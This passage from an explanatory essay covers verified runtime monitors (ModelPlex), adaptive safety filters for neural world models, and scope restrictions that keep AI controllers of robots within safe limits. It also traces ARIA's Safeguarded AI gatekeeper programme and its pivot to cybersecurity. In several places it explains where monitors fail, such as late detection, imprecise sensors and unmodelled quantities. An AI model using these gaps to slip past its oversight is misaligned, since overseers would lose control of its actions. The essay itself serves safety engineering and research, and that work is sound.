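Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. This matters less for a system that checks plans. SARA shield checks each movement proposed by the AI that controls the arm, without analysing the AI itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier could check a plan for the soup robot in the same way.

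However, the teams behind these cases had years to examine one narrow task, and an AI may propose a different kind of plan every hour. Reusing a model saves most of that work only if its assumptions hold for each new plan. The limit on how fast people move could be reused for many robots in many corridors. But if the next plan sends a robot up stairs, somebody has to notice that braking there may make it fall on a person below.

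## Can monitoring and a narrower scope keep the model adequate?

A robot whose model holds only on level floors can still be safe if it detects stairs in time or never goes near them. Neither approach requires making the whole model more precise. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold, so that a backup controller can take over if they don't. Narrowing the scope removes situations from the plan, so the model no longer has to cover them.

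### A monitor derived from the proof

Engineers were already pairing complicated controllers with simple backups in the 1990s, an arrangement called Simplex. A monitor decides when to switch to the backup, and the difficulty is knowing what it should check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the check from the same model that the safety proof covers.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller reads the level x at least every T seconds and sets the net inflow f, which can be anything from −1 to 1 litre per second. If the tank holds m litres, any inflow up to (m − x)/T is safe, because the tank cannot overflow before the controller's next decision. The method works as follows:

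1. Engineers prove that the model stays safe from every permitted starting state.
2. A theorem prover takes the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous reading to this one" and simplifies it until only arithmetic is left.
3. During operation, the monitor puts each pair of successive readings into that arithmetic.
4. If the arithmetic holds, the model could have produced the change, so the safety proof covers it. By induction, a system that started safely and has passed every check is still safe.
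5. If the arithmetic fails, the backup controller takes over.

For a tank whose level goes from x to x⁺ in t seconds, the monitor requires

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + f·t and 0 ≤ t ≤ T,

and it also checks that neither level is negative. It would be simpler to watch only for x > m, but by then the water is on the floor.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and contains 96, and an AI controller chooses the inflow rate every five seconds. The highest safe rate is 0.8 litres per second. If the controller commands 1 litre per second, the monitor discards the command before the valve moves, and the backup closes the valve. If it commands 0.6, the tank should contain 99 litres after five seconds. A reading of 99.5 would show that the model is wrong about the valve, and the backup could still close it before the tank overflowed.

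A valve that jams fully open is worse, because it lets in five litres before the next reading, one of which overflows. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a check that looks ahead, using a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If the real inflow can exceed the commanded inflow by 0.3 litres per second, the controller may command at most 0.5 litres per second. To cover the jammed valve as well, the controller would have to keep the level at or below 95 litres, and the backup would have to open a drain, since closing the valve no longer works. If there is no known limit on the departure, no monitor can guarantee safety between readings.

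These checks take very little computation, because evaluation time grows only in proportion to the length of the arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for existing verified models of cruise control, train control and a ground robot. Simplex monitors mainly guard against bad commands, whereas ModelPlex monitors also check the physics and are proved correct, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), which was tested on commodity robots, extends the proof to the program that runs on the machine. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings fit the model, which the monitors check.

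### When a mismatch comes too late

A monitor needs sensors for the quantities in the model, and inaccurate sensors hide errors. If the tank's level sensor can be off by half a litre, two readings can misstate the change by a litre, so the reading of 99.5 no longer proves that anything is wrong. The engineer has to include this uncertainty in the model before proving it safe, which lowers the highest permitted inflow from 0.8 to 0.7 litres per second. Some quantities have no sensor. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows how a monitor can check for a disturbance such as wheel slip indirectly, through its effect on quantities the robot can measure.

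They also prove that a backup can always recover from a bad command if it replaces the command before it takes effect. A physical departure from the model has already begun by the time a sensor registers it, and "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". The safety margin therefore has to be at least

closing speed × (time between readings + processing time + time for the backup to work).

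Suppose the soup robot takes a camera reading every 0.1 seconds, needs another 0.1 seconds to process it, and takes a full second to stop without spilling. If a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second while it moves at 0.5, the margin has to be 2.4 metres. The corridor plan had a margin of 0.2 metres, which the person could cross in 0.13 seconds once they had moved further than the model allows. Even stopping in time is not a fully safe fallback, because the person could still walk into the open pot of hot soup the robot is holding.

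Some assumptions are tested only in an emergency. Strauss and Mitsch use ModelPlex with the rule for following distances, so the safety proof covers each step of a real drive that matches the model. But in the wet-road example, where the brakes achieve less than the model assumes, the car can drive for hours without a mismatch, because gentle braking reaches neither the assumed limit nor the real one. The monitor first detects the error when the car in front brakes hard. By then the rear car is already braking as hard as it can, so the backup controller has no better action available. A short brake test on an empty stretch of road would reveal the problem earlier.

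A monitor also does not check anything the model leaves out. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their monitor for the tank remains valid if an irrelevant quantity changes, such as the water's temperature. This is convenient when the only concern is an overflow, but the monitor would raise no alarm if the water became hot enough to scald someone. A monitor that tracks the position of the soup pot would likewise fail to detect a spill, unless the moving soup pushed the pot noticeably off its predicted path.

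Monitoring greatly reduces the precision that a long plan needs, but only for errors the monitor catches in time. For 99 percent confidence over an eight-hour shift without a monitor, the model could be wrong at most once in 29 million steps. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 model errors in time, and the backup always works, the model could be wrong once in 290,000 steps. Engineers would need evidence that the monitor catches that many, though, and test runs provide little if model errors are rare. Deliberately creating errors gives more data, but only about the kinds of error that engineers have thought of.

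### A filter that adapts to prediction errors

ModelPlex requires a model written as equations. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies a related idea to robots whose world model is a neural network. Such robots can use a safety filter, which replaces a planned action with a safer one if the planned action seems likely to cause harm. The filter usually learns what is dangerous from the world model's predictions, so it can repeat that model's mistakes.

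Cao and Bansal's filter measures those mistakes as the robot works. At each step:

1. The world model predicts a compressed description of the next situation.
2. The filter compares this prediction with a description based on the actual camera images. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
3. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction. The radius tends to grow when errors exceed it and can shrink when they don't.
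4. It searches within that radius for the situation with the worst safety score.
5. If that score is too low, a separate safety policy takes over.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. An older filter relied on differences between the outputs of several networks, but the outputs stayed similar and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter's prediction error rose sharply at the edge of the patch, and the filter steered the car away.

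In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the predictions or delayed the images, the arm completed the task most often with their filter. The filter based on disagreement led to even fewer accidents, but it often stalled the arm because it treated every unfamiliar situation as unsafe.

They also made 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements with different filters. Images were delayed by ten frames, or two-thirds of a second, in some runs. Of the throws in those runs that would otherwise have missed, their filter rescued twice as many as the best competing filter. Each step took about 40 milliseconds, fast enough for an arm that makes 15 decisions a second.

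These are good results for a system with an unreliable model, but Cao and Bansal state that the method "does not provide formal safety guarantees". Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often an accident happens. With the settings for the real arm, the limit for a ten-second run is 56 percent of the steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75 percent. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

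The filter also measures errors only in the network's compressed description. If a soup robot's network left out the soup level, the predicted and observed descriptions could match while the pot was overflowing.

### Restricting where a robot works

Operators can avoid many gaps in a model by limiting where and when they use it. Suppose the soup robot may move only while nobody else is in the corridor, and sensors on the doors stop it when somebody enters. The verifier then needs to model the doors, the sensors and the time the robot takes to stop, instead of predicting how people behave around the pot. The corridor must also be long enough for the robot to stop well before anybody reaches it.

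The corridor is 60 metres long, so a trip takes two minutes at half a metre per second. If people arrive independently at a steady average rate r, the chance that nobody interrupts a trip lasting time t is e^(−rt).

| Time of day | Average time between arrivals | Trips without an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 30 minutes | 94% |
| Afternoon | 2 minutes | 37% |
| Lunchtime | 20 seconds | 0.25% |

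The restricted robot is easy to certify, but it works well only at night, when few soup deliveries are needed. At lunchtime it would finish about one trip in 400. The hospital could close the corridor to everyone else, but then staff and patients would need another route.

A restriction is also an assumption that something has to enforce or monitor. Limiting a robot to dry floors is of little use if the robot cannot detect a puddle before reaching it.

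### Devices that are easy to verify

Omohundro's idea of designing new machines with the proof in mind could help with the soup robot's battery, which stores enough energy to boil the soup. A two-minute trip at 100 watts uses only 12,000 joules. If the robot carried only that much, conservation of energy would be enough to prove that the battery could warm five litres of water by at most about half a degree. A small battery can still burn a hand that touches it, but the worst case is far less severe. But the robot would have to recharge after every trip and would have no reserve if someone blocked its way.

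A physical barrier can make most of the detail on the other side irrelevant. With a strong, locked and insulated lid on the pot, the verifier doesn't need to model how the soup moves, how hard the robot brakes or when a person might step out. It still has to show that the outside stays cool enough to touch and that the lid withstands a fall. If the full pot weighs seven kilograms and drops one metre, it hits the floor with about 70 joules, an impact engineers can reproduce in a test.

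The lid also makes the robot less useful, because the robot can't serve soup along the way. On arrival, a nurse has to unlock the pot and ladle out hot soup next to a patient. The delivery certificate doesn't cover that step, so some of the risk has moved from the robot to the nurse.

The hospital could instead cool the soup to 40 degrees, which is too cool to burn anyone. The burn specification would then hold whatever the robot or the people did. But bacteria grow well in food kept at that temperature, so checking the plan would now require a model of food poisoning. A restriction that simplifies one part of the world model can make another part matter more.

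### How Safeguarded AI narrowed its scope

The research programme behind much of this debate has also changed scope. davidad's 2022 plan left little room for restrictions, because the AI was meant to end the acute risk period. The AI might spend its first years building "planetary-scale infrastructure", and its top-level policy might run for decades. The world model therefore had to cover all the science critical to the task. In March 2024, davidad added a note that his ARIA thesis had made most of the 2022 draft outdated.

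Dalrymple's 2024 thesis instead proposes a gatekeeper, an AI system that keeps another AI within agreed limits for a given application. The gatekeeper's model covers only the "task-relevant aspects of the real world". The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials. The modelling language still had to connect domains because, for example, an epidemic lockdown changes electricity demand.

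In the long term, Dalrymple still hoped to convince researchers worldwide that AI with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI systems within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI would. In his simplified game-theoretic model, competing developers would then have good reason to cooperate on the safer path.

In November 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought future models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. The programme would instead build broader tools for mathematical assurance, covering software and hardware as well as physical control systems.

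davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. His first reason for choosing such applications was that AI was likely to change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed an impact sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. His second was that people would need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks.

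Such a firewall works like the lid on the pot. A proof can show that it blocks every message without valid credentials, and that proof needs no model of pumps, pipes or chlorine. The firewall would make an attack on a waterworks much harder, but it would not stop an authorised operator, or an AI with valid credentials, from adding too much chlorine. To rule that out, the verifier would still need a model of the water.

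The programme later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. On its programme page, ARIA again gives the pace of AI progress as the reason, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Existing projects on physical applications will continue until their scheduled end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

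According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme made the overall change because AI had progressed faster than it expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks easier and the need is urgent.

Neither reason was a failure of physical modelling, and the thesis still lists medical devices, water treatment and robots around people as possible applications. For physical systems, it describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, much as in ModelPlex. It also calls for tools that compare incoming observations with the world model and alert people to anomalies, as an extra layer of defence.

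The change is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate physical world model, but it means the programme will produce less evidence on that question than planned. The programme's call for cybersecurity projects ran until July 1, 2026, with one track for building and verifying critical components and another for trying to break them. ARIA's more recent *Funded projects* page invites further applications to the first track on a rolling basis.
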